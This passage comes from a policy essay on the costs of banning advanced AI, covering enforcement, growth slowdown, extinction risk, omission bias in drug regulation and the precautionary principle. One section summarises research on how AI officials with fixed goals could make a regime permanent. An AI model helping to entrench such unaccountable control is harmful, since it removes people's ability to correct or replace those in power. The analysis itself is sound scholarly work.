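A ban on only some AI work needs more careful inspections than a total ban, because inspectors have to tell permitted work from forbidden work. A fixed limit on training computation would also quickly become less effective as training became more efficient. If efficiency had improved tenfold a year since 2023, a model trained today with GPT-4's computation would match one trained with a thousand times as much in 2023. Governments would have to lower the limit repeatedly to keep restricting the same capabilities, and each reduction would bring more companies, universities and eventually private individuals under inspection.

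Peter Barnett expects that any halt longer than a few months would need some restrictions on research. He and his colleagues list possible measures, including tracking where leading researchers live and work, monitoring their computers, and training AI models to refuse to help with forbidden research. They consider tracking researchers feasible now, but they say that methods for monitoring or restricting consumer computers lack even working prototypes. They hope such controls won't be necessary.

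Few people can currently advance frontier AI, so watching them would be intrusive but far from mass surveillance. This would become less effective as new people learned from research already published and better computers let more of them test their ideas. The replies to Matthew Barnett are convincing for a halt of ten or perhaps twenty years, but they do not show that governments could maintain a ban for centuries without watching a large share of the population, unless AI progress turns out to depend heavily on scale or governments keep chip production shut down.

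### Could a world government last forever?

If a ban did lead to a world government, that government could be very hard to remove, as the economist Bryan Caplan has argued. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, he points out that the Soviet Union and Maoist China changed because later leaders lost faith in the system, rather than through popular uprisings. Those leaders lost faith partly because they could see that other countries were richer and freer. The leaders of a totalitarian world government would have no other countries to compare theirs with. New technology might also help them choose loyal successors or stay alive longer. Caplan estimated a 5% chance that such a government will emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least a thousand more.

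That figure is a personal guess, and it covers every way such a government might arise. An agency that inspects data centres is far from being a totalitarian state. Under a treaty between independent countries, each country would still have rivals and foreign examples to learn from, but those rivalries also make the treaty likely to break down. A world government would remove the danger of a rival breaking the ban, but it would also remove the foreign competition that Caplan thinks helped end earlier dictatorships.

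Caplan also warned that exaggerated fears of disaster might be the best excuse for creating a world government. The investor Peter Thiel made a religious version of this argument in four private lectures in San Francisco in autumn 2025, which newspapers reported from leaked recordings. Thiel said that the Antichrist would gain power by constantly talking about the end of the world and promising peace and safety. In his view, fear of AI, nuclear war and climate change could lead people to accept a single world state that stopped scientific progress. He named Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as the kind of people he meant.

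Thiel accepts that technology could cause a catastrophe. His warning is a useful reminder that frightened people may give up freedoms they never get back, but it is not evidence that any particular AI treaty would lead to a world state, and Yudkowsky himself opposes a permanent ban. Thiel also has business interests on the other side of the debate, since he invests in AI and co-founded Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to police forces and intelligence agencies.

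### Could AI make enforcement permanent?

Even the strictest human government has depended on officials who age, change their minds and sometimes rebel. AI could remove that dependence, according to "Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In" (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They consider what a regime could do with AI that matched human abilities and reliably pursued the goals its makers gave it:

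- It could store a detailed record of its goals in digital form, with many copies and error correction, so that the goals never changed by accident. It could even keep AI systems that understood the founders' wishes and consult them whenever a dispute arose.
- It could replace officials, police and soldiers with AI systems, so that no human could stop the regime by refusing an order. It could regularly compare these systems with the originals and reset any that had changed.
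- It could spread copies widely enough to survive natural disasters. If it also held most of the world's military and economic power, no outsider could overthrow it.

"AGI and Lock-in" concludes that a regime enforced by advanced AI could last for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. The paper claims only that this will become possible, not that anyone will do it, and the claim depends on solving the problem of making AI reliably follow its goals. Solving that problem would remove much of the original reason for banning AI, but a regime that liked its power might keep the ban anyway.

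The ban might forbid systems that its enforcers need, depending on what it covers. A ban on all AI that matches human abilities would cover the AI officials and soldiers that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe. Enforcers who obeyed it would have to rely on people, and their regime could decay like any other. If they exempted themselves, they would have a monopoly on such AI. They would risk losing control of it, which the ban was supposed to prevent, and they could keep developing technology that was denied to everyone else. That future might be terrible, but technology would not necessarily stagnate.

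AI that is already legal could make enforcement much stricter. Bostrom's freedom tags rely on computers to pick out suspicious behaviour, and today's models can transcribe conversations, read messages and flag some of them for human attention. Peter Barnett and colleagues suggest a more limited use, in which AI auditors would look for forbidden work without revealing a company's other secrets to human inspectors, but they say the technology is not ready. Such tools would reduce the number of people needed for surveillance, but the ban would still depend on loyal human leaders, whose successors might not want to keep it.

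A ban on superintelligence alone would do less damage to technology than a broad ban, but it might give enforcers better tools for making it permanent. It might allow AI that could do an official's whole job, and enforcers could use that AI without breaking their own rules.

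## What would happen to a world without advanced AI

A ban on advanced AI, even one that lasted for centuries, would cause permanent stagnation only if human researchers could not get much further without it. In that case, people would still live with nuclear weapons and the means to engineer new diseases, and might not survive them.

### Research is getting harder

Many economic models treat long-run growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the growth each one produces. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones et al., 2020) found that the number of researchers is rising substantially while the output of each is falling sharply, across many industries, products and firms. Keeping Moore's law going, for example, takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, a doubling every ten or eleven years.

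Growth can continue when ideas get harder to find, but it slows down unless the number of researchers keeps rising. Estimates reported by Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, imply that each doubling of productivity makes it about eight times as hard to keep growing at the same rate. Let *a* be productivity as a multiple of today's, and *g* today's yearly growth rate. A constant number of researchers then produces growth of *g*/*a*³ a year, and after *t* years

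*a* = (1 + 3*gt*)^(1/3)

If *g* is 1%, productivity roughly triples in 1,000 years and rises almost sevenfold in 10,000. A hundredfold rise takes 33 million years.

This is probably the best argument that humanity needs advanced AI to reach technological maturity. But it extrapolates from an estimate based on recent decades to periods far longer than recorded history, and nobody knows how high productivity would be at maturity. On the impersonal view, even 33 million years would be only about 3% of a billion-year future, provided that humanity survived them.

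In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2026), Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues dispute the claim that ideas are getting harder to find. They found that American firms now get more patents from the same amount of research, and that the link between patents and productivity growth has stayed fairly steady for four decades. The part of firms' growth that patents don't explain has declined. Firms may be patenting smaller inventions, although the 2025 version of the paper reported little evidence of a general decline in high-quality patents.

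How much harm an AI ban would do depends partly on who is right in this dispute. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that if Bloom and colleagues are right, the remedy for slow growth is more researchers, which AI could supply in enormous numbers. If Fort and colleagues are right, something other than a shortage of ideas is holding growth back, and a ban would do less harm.

### What happens if the population shrinks

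The number of researchers might not even stay constant. Jones points out that women in China and in high-income countries have about 1.7 children on average, while a stable population needs slightly more than two. He therefore asks what happens to growth if the world's population falls indefinitely.

In his simplest model, the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to the population, which shrinks at a rate of *η* a year. Income per person then rises towards a ceiling of

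*y*\* = *y*₀e^(*g*/*η*)

where *y*₀ is income today. If growth starts at 1% a year and the population falls by 1% a year, the ceiling is about 2.7 times today's income. If ideas also get harder to find, it is only 60% to 90% above today's. Meanwhile, a population of 8 billion would fall to about 7 million in 700 years. Jones calls this outcome the "Empty Planet". It would be a form of permanent stagnation that needed no ban at all.

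Governments could encourage people to have more children, but in Jones's example they can wait too long. Once productivity growth falls below about 0.1% a year, there is already so much knowledge per person that the ideas of additional children add very little. Even the best possible policy would then let the population dwindle.

Jones stresses that this is not a forecast. He mentions three ways the world might escape:

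- AI and other automation could produce enough ideas to replace the missing people.
- Medicine could reduce the death rate to zero.
- Groups that have many children could come to make up most of the population.

A broad AI ban would block the first escape route from population decline and might delay the second, but it wouldn't affect the third, the growth of groups that have large families. Suppose 1% of people belonged to groups that grew by 1% a year while everyone else declined by 1% a year. If children in these groups kept having large families, the groups would be the majority after about 230 years. Population decline therefore looks more likely to slow research for a few centuries than to end it forever.

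### Why other technologies might keep improving

Jeffrey Heninger, who has studied several technologies that people chose not to pursue, argues in *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* that a long halt to AI would leave the rest of society much as it is. He compares it to the long halt in building new American nuclear plants. Economic growth was probably somewhat slower than it would have been otherwise, but other industries kept innovating. Someone told in 1978 that Americans would build no new nuclear plants until 2023 might have expected a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a police state.

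Heninger was replying to people who expected much worse, such as the blogger Scott Alexander, who gave a chance of more than 50% that a world without AI would be dead or "careening towards Venezuela" within 100 years. Heninger agrees that engineered diseases, slow growth and threats to democracy are real problems, but he thinks the chance of disaster is far below 50%. He suspects that people in the San Francisco Bay Area overrate AI because so much of their local economy depends on software, just as people in Detroit in 1950 would have overrated cars. He expects plenty of progress without AI and is especially excited about nuclear fusion and space settlement.

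Nuclear power is an imperfect comparison because it only produces electricity, whereas AI can do research in almost any field. Another of Heninger's examples also weakens his argument. Bell Labs produced many advances, including the transistor, information theory and the Unix operating system, before the break-up of its parent company in the 1980s scattered its researchers. He suggests that some technologies may not exist today as a result. If losing one laboratory can prevent technologies from being developed, losing an entire way of doing research could prevent far more.

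Heninger's argument is still convincing for the next century. People made rapid progress for two hundred years without AI, and a ban would not take away the methods they used. He says that most of his evidence concerns halts of about 50 years and that there is much less evidence about halts of 1,000 years. Over that longer period, falling output per researcher matters much more than the history of nuclear power.

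A ban on superintelligence alone would make stagnation less of a problem, because today's AI could keep speeding up research. Even if the permitted systems never became more capable, cheaper computing would let people run more of them. By the estimates Jones reports, a thousandfold increase in research effort would let the economy keep growing at today's rate until productivity was ten times as high. A ban on present AI would make progress depend on the number of human researchers, and it could then slow almost to a stop.

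### How long humanity might survive

If the background risk of extinction is a constant *r* a year, humanity has an even chance of surviving for about 0.693/*r* years. That is about 700 years at a risk of 0.1% a year, and about 700,000 years at a risk of one in 10,000 per century.

The economist Nicholas Stern assumed the 0.1% figure in his review of climate change economics to allow for the possibility of extinction. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought it at least ten times too high, according to *Extinction risk and longtermism*. Other estimates are higher. Participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median 19% chance of extinction by 2100, and Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six. Ord attributed more than half of that risk to AI.

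Ord's estimate of one in 10,000 per century covers only natural hazards, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. It rests on much better evidence, because our species has survived these hazards for about 200,000 years. If the risk of extinction from them had been 0.1% a year, the chance of lasting that long would have been effectively zero. A 2019 study by Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues put the natural risk below one in 870,000 a year, which is consistent with Ord's estimate.

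| Estimate | Risk | Time until survival odds are even |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference, 2008 | 19% by 2100 | About 300 years |
| Ord, all risks | One in six per century | About 380 years |
| Stern | 0.1% a year | About 700 years |
| Ord, without AI | About 7.4% per century | About 900 years |
| Ng | 0.01% a year or less | At least 7,000 years |
| Ord, natural hazards only | One in 10,000 per century | About 700,000 years |

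Nearly all the danger in the higher estimates comes from human technology, and those estimates are mostly guesswork. Nobody has data on how often civilisations with nuclear weapons destroy themselves. People who attend a conference on global catastrophes are also likely to be unusually worried about them.

Uncertainty about the yearly risk of extinction makes long survival more likely than Stern's figure of 0.1% suggests. If the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.01%, humanity has a 50% chance of surviving about 1,800 years and an 18% chance of surviving 10,000 years. If the risk were known to be 0.1%, the chance of surviving 10,000 years would be almost zero.

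### Could faster growth make humanity safer?

A society that stops progressing cannot invent new protections against the dangers it already faces. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that stagnation could therefore make a catastrophe inevitable. In their first model, the yearly risk depends only on how advanced technology is, so the total risk at each level depends on how long people stay there. Suppose humanity has to pass through a stage with a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year. The total risk is about 18% if this takes 200 years and about 9.5% if it takes 100. If progress stops during that stage, the yearly risk stays at 0.1% forever, and the chance of survival falls towards zero.

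Faster growth helps only if a safer stage lies ahead. If risk stays high however advanced technology becomes, a catastrophe is eventually certain, however fast growth is. Its timing would still matter, though, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that faster growth can sometimes shorten a civilisation's expected survival time. A primitive society with very little dangerous technology might last much longer than an advanced one.

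They expect safety to improve because people value it more, compared with extra consumption, as incomes rise. The same effect appears in Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma*. Risk may therefore rise at first and later fall, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. In an illustrative example, the risk is 0.1% a year in 2024, peaks around 2049 and then falls towards zero. Humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely in this example is about 65%, and skipping ahead ten years would raise it by about 0.7 percentage points.

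In this example, very slow growth is no better than stagnation. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if potential consumption eventually grows more than 100,000-fold each time the number of years grows tenfold. With a constant number of researchers and ideas that get harder to find at the rate described earlier, it would only about double. If both models were right, ordinary human research would be far too slow to make humanity safe.

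That conclusion depends on several assumptions:

- The danger comes from having risky technologies. If it comes only from developing new ones, a complete halt is the safest choice.
- All technologies speed up or slow down together.
- People value extra consumption much less as they get richer. Otherwise, they never spend enough on safety.
- Governments balance safety against consumption about as well as they can.

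The first two assumptions fit AI badly. Superintelligence carries a large transition risk that a ban could avoid, and a ban could slow AI while vaccines and other protective technologies kept improving. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their results are not an argument against regulating risky technologies. They favour well-targeted safety measures that do little to slow wider progress. A narrow ban on superintelligence could qualify, but one that shut down chip production indefinitely probably would not.

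In a revised version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that once any risky technology exists, the safest growth rate is typically above zero and may easily be high. This is a good reason to fear general stagnation. But if superintelligence is dangerous enough, a world that banned it and kept growing in other ways could still be safer than either a stagnant world or one that built it.

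The assumption about governments is also doubtful. In the discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter on an early draft objected that countries, however rich, may spend money on war and dangerous technology because they fear being conquered. Wealth alone did not persuade the United States to give up nuclear weapons, for example, so a richer world might not be much safer unless countries also learned to cooperate.

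### Would the dangerous period ever end?

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that humanity is in a temporary period of high risk. In *High risk, low reward*, he points out that people who think risk is high usually blame powerful new technologies. Since future technologies will probably be more powerful, the same reasoning suggests that risk will go up.

Thorstad finds the usual reasons for optimism weak. The hope that humanity will become wiser lacks detail about how this would happen or why it would reduce risk so much. Safety research can create new dangers. For example, a technology for pushing asteroids away from Earth could also push them towards it. Every country benefits when another pays to reduce global risks, so each has a reason to leave the work to others.

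Thorstad also criticised a 2020 version of Aschenbrenner's model, in which consumption causes the danger, arguing that technology itself causes most of it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the later model addresses this criticism because more advanced technology directly raises the risk in it. The later model doesn't address Thorstad's doubts about governments, and they accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result.

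If Thorstad is right, humanity might be almost as safe under stagnation as under progress, and stagnation would prevent far fewer future lives than Bostrom's estimates suggest. With a constant 20% risk of extinction each century, humanity can expect to last only about four more centuries, whether or not it keeps progressing. Permanently halving that risk would raise this to only nine. On these assumptions, humanity would die out before it could settle the galaxies that a ban supposedly puts out of reach.

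Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI could end the danger because, he says, it raises too many questions for one paper. A reader responding to a summary by Harris (2023) complained that this possibility is the main reason most people expect the danger to end. Another reader, Wei Dai, argued that a technologically mature civilisation could defend itself against every known threat and would no longer face surprises from new technology. A stagnant civilisation would also face fewer surprises, but it might never be able to build those defences. This makes a permanent ban look worse, unless narrower AI and human research could provide the defences.

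### Would stagnation end in recovery or collapse?

A stagnant world could last only until someone lifted or broke the ban, or humanity went extinct. If *b* is the yearly chance that the ban ends and *r* is the yearly chance of extinction, and both stay constant, the chance that extinction comes first is *r*/(*b* + *r*). One value of *b* in the table is 1.5%, roughly the yearly rate at which national bans on nuclear power have ended.

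| Yearly chance that the ban ends | Extinction comes first if *r* is 0.1% | Extinction comes first if *r* is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 6% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 91% | 50% |

An ordinary ban would therefore probably end before humanity went extinct. Progress could then resume, but this would bring back the risk of launching superintelligence. Extinction would be more likely to come first only if the ban were extremely durable or the background risk were higher than Stern assumed.

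Civilisation might also collapse without everyone dying. In 2003 the astronomer Martin Rees put the chance of a collapse by 2100 at 50%, or about 0.7% a year. A collapse would probably destroy the agencies that enforced the ban and the factories that made AI chips. If survivors rebuilt, they would have to decide about AI again. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that a world sent back to 1924 would face nuclear standoffs and the other dangers of the past century again, and that enough repetitions would presumably end in catastrophe.

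Stable stagnation would need a regime that could suppress AI and also prevent wars and engineered pandemics. The global police state that critics of a ban fear might manage both for a while, because it could use the same surveillance to find secret AI projects and people making biological weapons. It would still have to keep its population from shrinking and its leaders from starting a disaster. Even if the combined yearly chance of collapse, extinction or a restart were only 0.1%, the stagnation would have almost no chance of lasting 10,000 years.

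Stagnation is unlikely to be stable over the very long term. Under a narrow ban, progress would probably continue in other fields and eventually make the ban hard to maintain, so AI development would most likely resume. A broad ban under a strong world government could last much longer and would be more likely to end in collapse or extinction.

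## Why harms from acting are weighed more than harms from not acting

How long a ban on AI lasted would depend partly on how officials weighed two kinds of mistake. Errors of commission cause harm by allowing or doing something dangerous, and errors of omission cause harm by blocking or not doing something beneficial. Critics of AI restrictions argue that people fear errors of commission far more, which would make a ban too easy to start and too hard to end. The evidence, mainly from psychology and drug regulation, gives good reason to worry that a ban would be too hard to end, but much less reason to think it would be too easy to start.

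### Experiments on omission bias

Omission bias is the tendency to prefer a harmful omission to a less harmful action. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked 20 people to imagine a flu that would kill 10 of every 10,000 young children. A vaccine would prevent the flu, but its side effects might kill some children. Participants said how many vaccine deaths per 10,000 they would accept and still vaccinate their own child. Anyone concerned only with the child's survival should accept up to nine. The average answer was about 5.5, and it was nearly the same for supporting a law requiring vaccination.

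The cause of death also mattered. Participants tolerated about seven deaths if the vaccinated children died of flu that the vaccine had failed to prevent, rather than of side effects.

Participants were more reluctant to vaccinate when information was missing. When they learned that only 100 of every 10,000 children were susceptible to the side effects, and that no test could identify those children, the average death rate they would accept from the vaccine fell to about 4.5 per 10,000, although the question was still about the overall death rate. Similar uncertainty about who was susceptible to the flu made no significant difference. People may judge AI the same way. Nobody knows how a superintelligence would behave, and that is much more noticeable than how little anyone knows about a future without one.

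These results are easy to exaggerate. Most participants showed no bias, and a minority lowered the average. The scale also stopped at 10, so careless answers could only make people look too cautious. Connolly and Reb questioned in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions* whether such studies show a bias at all. Ritov and Baron themselves note that people in positions of responsibility can prefer to act.

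*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), a meta-analysis by Siu Kit Yeung, Tijen Yay and Gilad Feldman, combined 49 results from 21 samples. On average, people judged harmful actions more harshly than harmful omissions by 0.45 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). With a gap that size, a person judging an action would be harsher than another person judging the matching omission about 62% of the time. Some checks suggested that journals had favoured positive results, so the true effect may be smaller. A poster by the same three researchers, *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, suggests that the effect may weaken when the decision-maker has a lot of responsibility for the person affected.

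The effect was stronger for judgements of morality and blame than for decisions. A regulator with no omission bias may therefore still act as if he had it, if the people who will judge him have it.

### What followed the American drug law of 1962

Around 1960 the sedative thalidomide caused severe deformities in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. It never went on general sale in the United States because Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), considered the testing inadequate. *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977), by the political scientist David Seidman, reports that about 20,000 American patients still received it as an experimental drug, and ten deformed babies were born. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe, and removed the agency's deadline for deciding. One company submitted 27 pages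 to the agency for a drug in 1938 and about 72,000 pages for an anaesthetic in 1968.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had good reason to be cautious. Its commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, told Congress in 1974 that hearings criticising the approval of a drug had been too frequent to count, but that he could not find any hearing in the agency's history about a failure to approve one. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), published by the American free-market think tank FEE, says the people who die waiting for good drugs lie in an "invisible graveyard", because no newspaper can identify them.

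Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to measure the cost of the 1962 law in money rather than lives. American companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new active ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To find out whether the law was responsible, Peltzman built a model that predicted the number of new drugs from prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. The model fitted the earlier years well and predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962 if nothing had changed. As a second check, Peltzman compared the United States with Britain and found that the United States had introduced 13% more new drugs in 1960–61, but only about half as many in 1966–71.

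Peltzman found no convincing evidence that the law had reduced the share of ineffective drugs, and concluded that an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have worked about as well. He estimated that patients lost $300–400 million a year from drugs that never appeared and another $50 million from weaker competition, while saving roughly $100 million on ineffective drugs. The net loss was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on their spending on medicines.

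At Senate hearings in 1973, officials replied that the number of truly important new drugs had stayed steady for 22 years, and that they could not put a price on a child born without arms or legs. Senator Gaylord Nelson demanded that Peltzman name one valuable drug that Americans lacked. Peltzman, an economist, declined. Nelson objected more convincingly that Peltzman had judged drugs largely by their sales, although doctors often prescribe drugs they shouldn't. The 1973 article also leaves out safety, which was one of the law's main purposes. Peltzman's study is therefore strong evidence that the law reduced the number of new drugs, but weaker evidence that the law did more harm than good.

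The pharmacologist William Wardell had more influence because he could name drugs sold in Britain but not in the United States. In 1974 the director of the FDA's drug bureau withdrew the claim that American patients were missing nothing. The agency had approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, partly because one very suspicious official could block them, and its managers had already begun to fix this. So an overcautious regulator can correct itself. But Wardell's evidence depended on comparing two countries, and under a worldwide ban on AI there would be no country without the ban to use for comparison.

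Some people thought the FDA was too lenient. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader told the Senate that pressure from industry was a thousand times greater than that from consumer groups. In 1974, eleven FDA scientists complained that managers harassed them when they questioned a drug's safety. A government inquiry later found that managers had sidelined reviewers who were hostile to drug companies, but it did not find that the industry controlled the agency.

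Seidman's own explanation is that politicians care more about victims they can see. People will spend almost anything to rescue a trapped miner, but comparatively little per life on making mines safer. This bias leads to too much caution about new drugs, whose victims can testify to Congress, and too little about risks whose victims are only statistics, including the people a future AI might kill.

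### The best error rate depends on the disease

A drug regulator could eliminate its errors of commission by rejecting every drug. In practice, clinical trials usually allow a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will pass. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) calculated what this rate should be for 25 of the deadliest diseases in the United States.

Let α be the chance of approving a drug that does not work, and β the chance of rejecting one that does. Let *c*₁ be the harm per patient from a useless drug with side effects, and *c*₂ the harm per patient from going without a useful one. If half of all tested drugs work and *N* people have the disease, the expected harm from wrong decisions is

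½*N*(*c*₁α + *c*₂β)

For a trial of a given size, a lower α means a higher β, so the best compromise depends on *c*₁ and *c*₂. In their full model, Montazerhodjat and Lo also count harm to patients during the trial and choose the trial's size. They set *c*₁ at 0.07 for every drug, based on the average harm from medical treatment. They based *c*₂ on how much death and disability each disease causes, on a scale where death is 1.

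| Disease | *c*₂ | Best rate of false approval |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

For pancreatic cancer, rejecting a good drug does about ten times as much harm as approving a useless one, so the usual 2.5% rate is far too strict. The rate was too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lenient for the other five, including prostate cancer. FEE's article cites the study to support its claim that the agency is "far too conservative", but Montazerhodjat and Lo call such criticism "uninformed and vacuous" unless the critic specifies the burden of the disease. Their figures depend on rough assumptions, especially the use of a single value of *c*₁ for every drug.

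The same reasoning applies to AI. A system that reads medical scans should be held to a different standard from a superintelligence, and the right standard for a superintelligence depends on how long a rejection lasts.

Suppose officials must approve or reject a launch once and for all. On the earlier scale, where success is worth 1 and extinction 0, someone who values a permanently restricted world at 0.9 should approve the launch if the chance of extinction is below 10%.

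Suppose instead that a rejection lasts one year, and that tests during the year will reveal whether the system is dangerous. If the background risk is 0.1% a year, a wrong rejection loses only about 0.001, and immediate approval is better only if the chance of extinction is below about 0.1%.

The acceptable risk is therefore about a hundred times lower when a rejection is brief and informative. Officials could apply this stricter standard every year, with a sensible reason each time, while learning less and less from the tests. Their rejections would then amount to a permanent ban, without anyone having considered whether a permanent ban was justified.

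### The precautionary principle

Many laws and treaties contain some form of the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should guard against harm before they have proof of it. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials and activists issued in 1998, goes much further by putting the burden of proof on whoever proposes a potentially harmful activity. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* notes that this stronger version is not limited to serious or irreversible threats.

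Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the strong version of the principle "leads in no direction at all". Every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so the principle forbids them all. It would forbid both launching a superintelligence that might kill everyone and imposing a ban that might let people die of curable diseases or lead to a police state.

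Sunstein thinks people find the precautionary principle helpful only because they overlook some of the risks. They feel losses more keenly than missed gains, and they tend to assume that nature is benign. Ageing, for instance, seems so natural that few people would think to blame a ban on AI for deaths from old age. He adds that people worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. This could increase or reduce fear of AI, since films have made killer robots vivid but nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe.

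Sunstein's objection is much weaker against a principle that covers only the worst harms. He accepts that it makes sense to spend money on preventing a small chance of disaster, and he cites a collection of cases, including asbestos, in which governments responded too slowly. He later defended narrower precautionary principles for catastrophic and irreversible harms. It would be clear how to apply such a principle to superintelligence if extinction were the only irreversible outcome at stake. But permanent stagnation would be irreversible too, so officials would still have to compare how likely each outcome was.

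### The reversal test

People often prefer an arrangement just because it already exists. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with a much more reliable supply than the other. Both groups chose among six combinations of price and reliability. In the group with the reliable supply, 60.2% preferred what they had, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group received. In the other group, 58.3% preferred what they had, and only 5.8% wanted the better service at a higher price.

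Bostrom and Ord propose a test for this bias. Someone who thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity, and also bad to reduce it, should explain why the present amount is about right. Alignment Forum's *Reversal test* gives the example that people who object to longer lives should either welcome shorter ones or have strong reasons for thinking today's lifespan is ideal. The test only shifts the burden of proof, and Bostrom and Ord accept that a defender of the status quo can often meet it.

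Bostrom and Ord devised the reversal test for human enhancement, but EA Forum's *The reversal test* points out that it applies to any quantity that can go up or down, including the speed of AI development. Today's speed results from chip supply, investors' mood and competition between companies. Nobody chose it because it was safe, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if it were the best one.

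Few people in this debate think the present speed of AI development is best. Grace and Lifland want slower progress, and Bostrom's models sometimes favour faster progress followed by a short pause. All three pass the test, so it can't help us choose between them. Someone who does defend the present speed can reply that changing it would itself do harm, for example if a slowdown in one country gave the lead to a less careful rival. It is also unclear what counts as the status quo. Someone attached to the world as it is today might want to stop AI, while someone attached to today's policies would leave the companies alone.

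Suppose an earthquake damaged the Taiwanese factories that make most of the best AI chips, hurt no one, and set AI back ten years. People who would be relieved object only to the laws and inspections that governments would need to cause such a delay, not to the delay itself. Those who would want to rebuild the factories as fast as possible think the delay itself is harmful.

The reversal test could also be useful during a ban. If officials refused to relax a limit on computing power, critics could ask whether they wanted to tighten it. Officials who wanted to do neither would have to explain why a limit chosen years earlier was still right.

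### When it is reasonable to fear action more

Some of the extra weight that people give to errors of commission may be justified. The best reason is that some errors cannot be corrected. In drug regulation, though, errors of commission are easier to correct than errors of omission. If a bad drug injures patients, doctors report the injuries and the agency can withdraw it, but a good drug that never reaches the market produces no such evidence. Superintelligence could reverse this pattern, because people could lift a mistaken halt, while a fatal launch would leave no one alive to correct it. This argument is weaker if the halt also stops the research that could show it was a mistake.

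The danger also builds up when a society repeats the gamble. If it accepted a 2% risk of extinction for each of twenty valuable technologies, it would have about a one in three chance of being destroyed by one of them. Wrongly rejecting one of the twenty would still leave it with the other nineteen.

Many philosophers also think that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Ritov and Baron reject this for cases where the decision-maker knows the consequences. If the choice is between killing five people and letting ten die, all picked at random from the same population, then everyone is twice as likely to die if the decision-maker does nothing, so everyone should want the decision-maker to act. This argument is strong when everyone faces the same odds, but launching superintelligence would offer much more to a dying patient than to a healthy 20-year-old, who could reasonably refuse.

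The distinction between doing and allowing harm does not clearly favour a ban on superintelligence. It gives AI companies a stronger reason not to build superintelligence than it gives governments to forbid it. A company that decides not to build it merely allows people to die of diseases it might have cured. A government that bans it stops others from looking for a cure, like a bystander who holds back a lifeguard. The government can answer that superintelligence might kill everyone. Most moral views allow people to use force against a danger that serious, but whether this justifies a ban depends on how likely the danger is.

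Lack of consent is another reason to weigh harms from acting more heavily, though it cannot justify forbidding every risky action. Drivers endanger pedestrians without asking them, and most people accept this because they benefit from cars themselves and because the law makes careless drivers pay for the harm they do. Launching superintelligence might eventually benefit everyone, but if it went wrong, nobody could compensate the people it killed.

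These arguments justify weighing harm from a launch more heavily than equal expected harm from a temporary halt. They offer much less support for a permanent ban, which might be as hard to undo as a launch.

### Why the incentives in AI mostly favour speed

A drug company needs permission to sell a new drug, so a regulator who does nothing keeps it off the market. Most AI developers don't need permission to train a new model, so development continues if legislators do nothing. Omission bias therefore helps AI companies at present, since a ban would be the action and its sponsors would take the blame for any lost jobs or abandoned cures.

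Companies also have a financial incentive to launch dangerous systems. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could raise its value by 10% by launching a system with a 1% chance of killing everyone. The shareholders would have an expected gain of $99 billion and an expected loss of $10 billion. The expected number of deaths would be about 80 million, but no court could make the company pay for them. Executives would also die in the catastrophe, which should make them more careful, but less so if they believed a rival was about to launch something just as dangerous. Governments face similar pressure because each fears that another country will get ahead.

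Fear of blame makes drug regulators cautious, but it would not deter an official from approving an AI system that could cause extinction, because nobody would survive to blame them. If the official blocked a safe system, angry companies would complain within days. Officials can also be blamed for smaller accidents, which leave survivors, lawsuits and evidence. Fear of blame should therefore produce strict rules for small, visible harms and weak rules for the largest ones.

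Recent decisions fit that prediction fairly well:

| Date | Decision | Effect on AI rules |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | President Trump revoked an order under which developers of the most powerful models had to report safety tests to the government | Dropped |
| February 2025 | The European Commission said it would withdraw proposed rules on liability for harm caused by AI | Dropped |
| May 2025 | The United States outlawed publishing sexual images of people without their consent, including images made by AI | Tightened |
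| July 2025 | The US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ten-year block on state AI laws from a budget bill | State rules survived |
| September 2025 | California required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Tightened |
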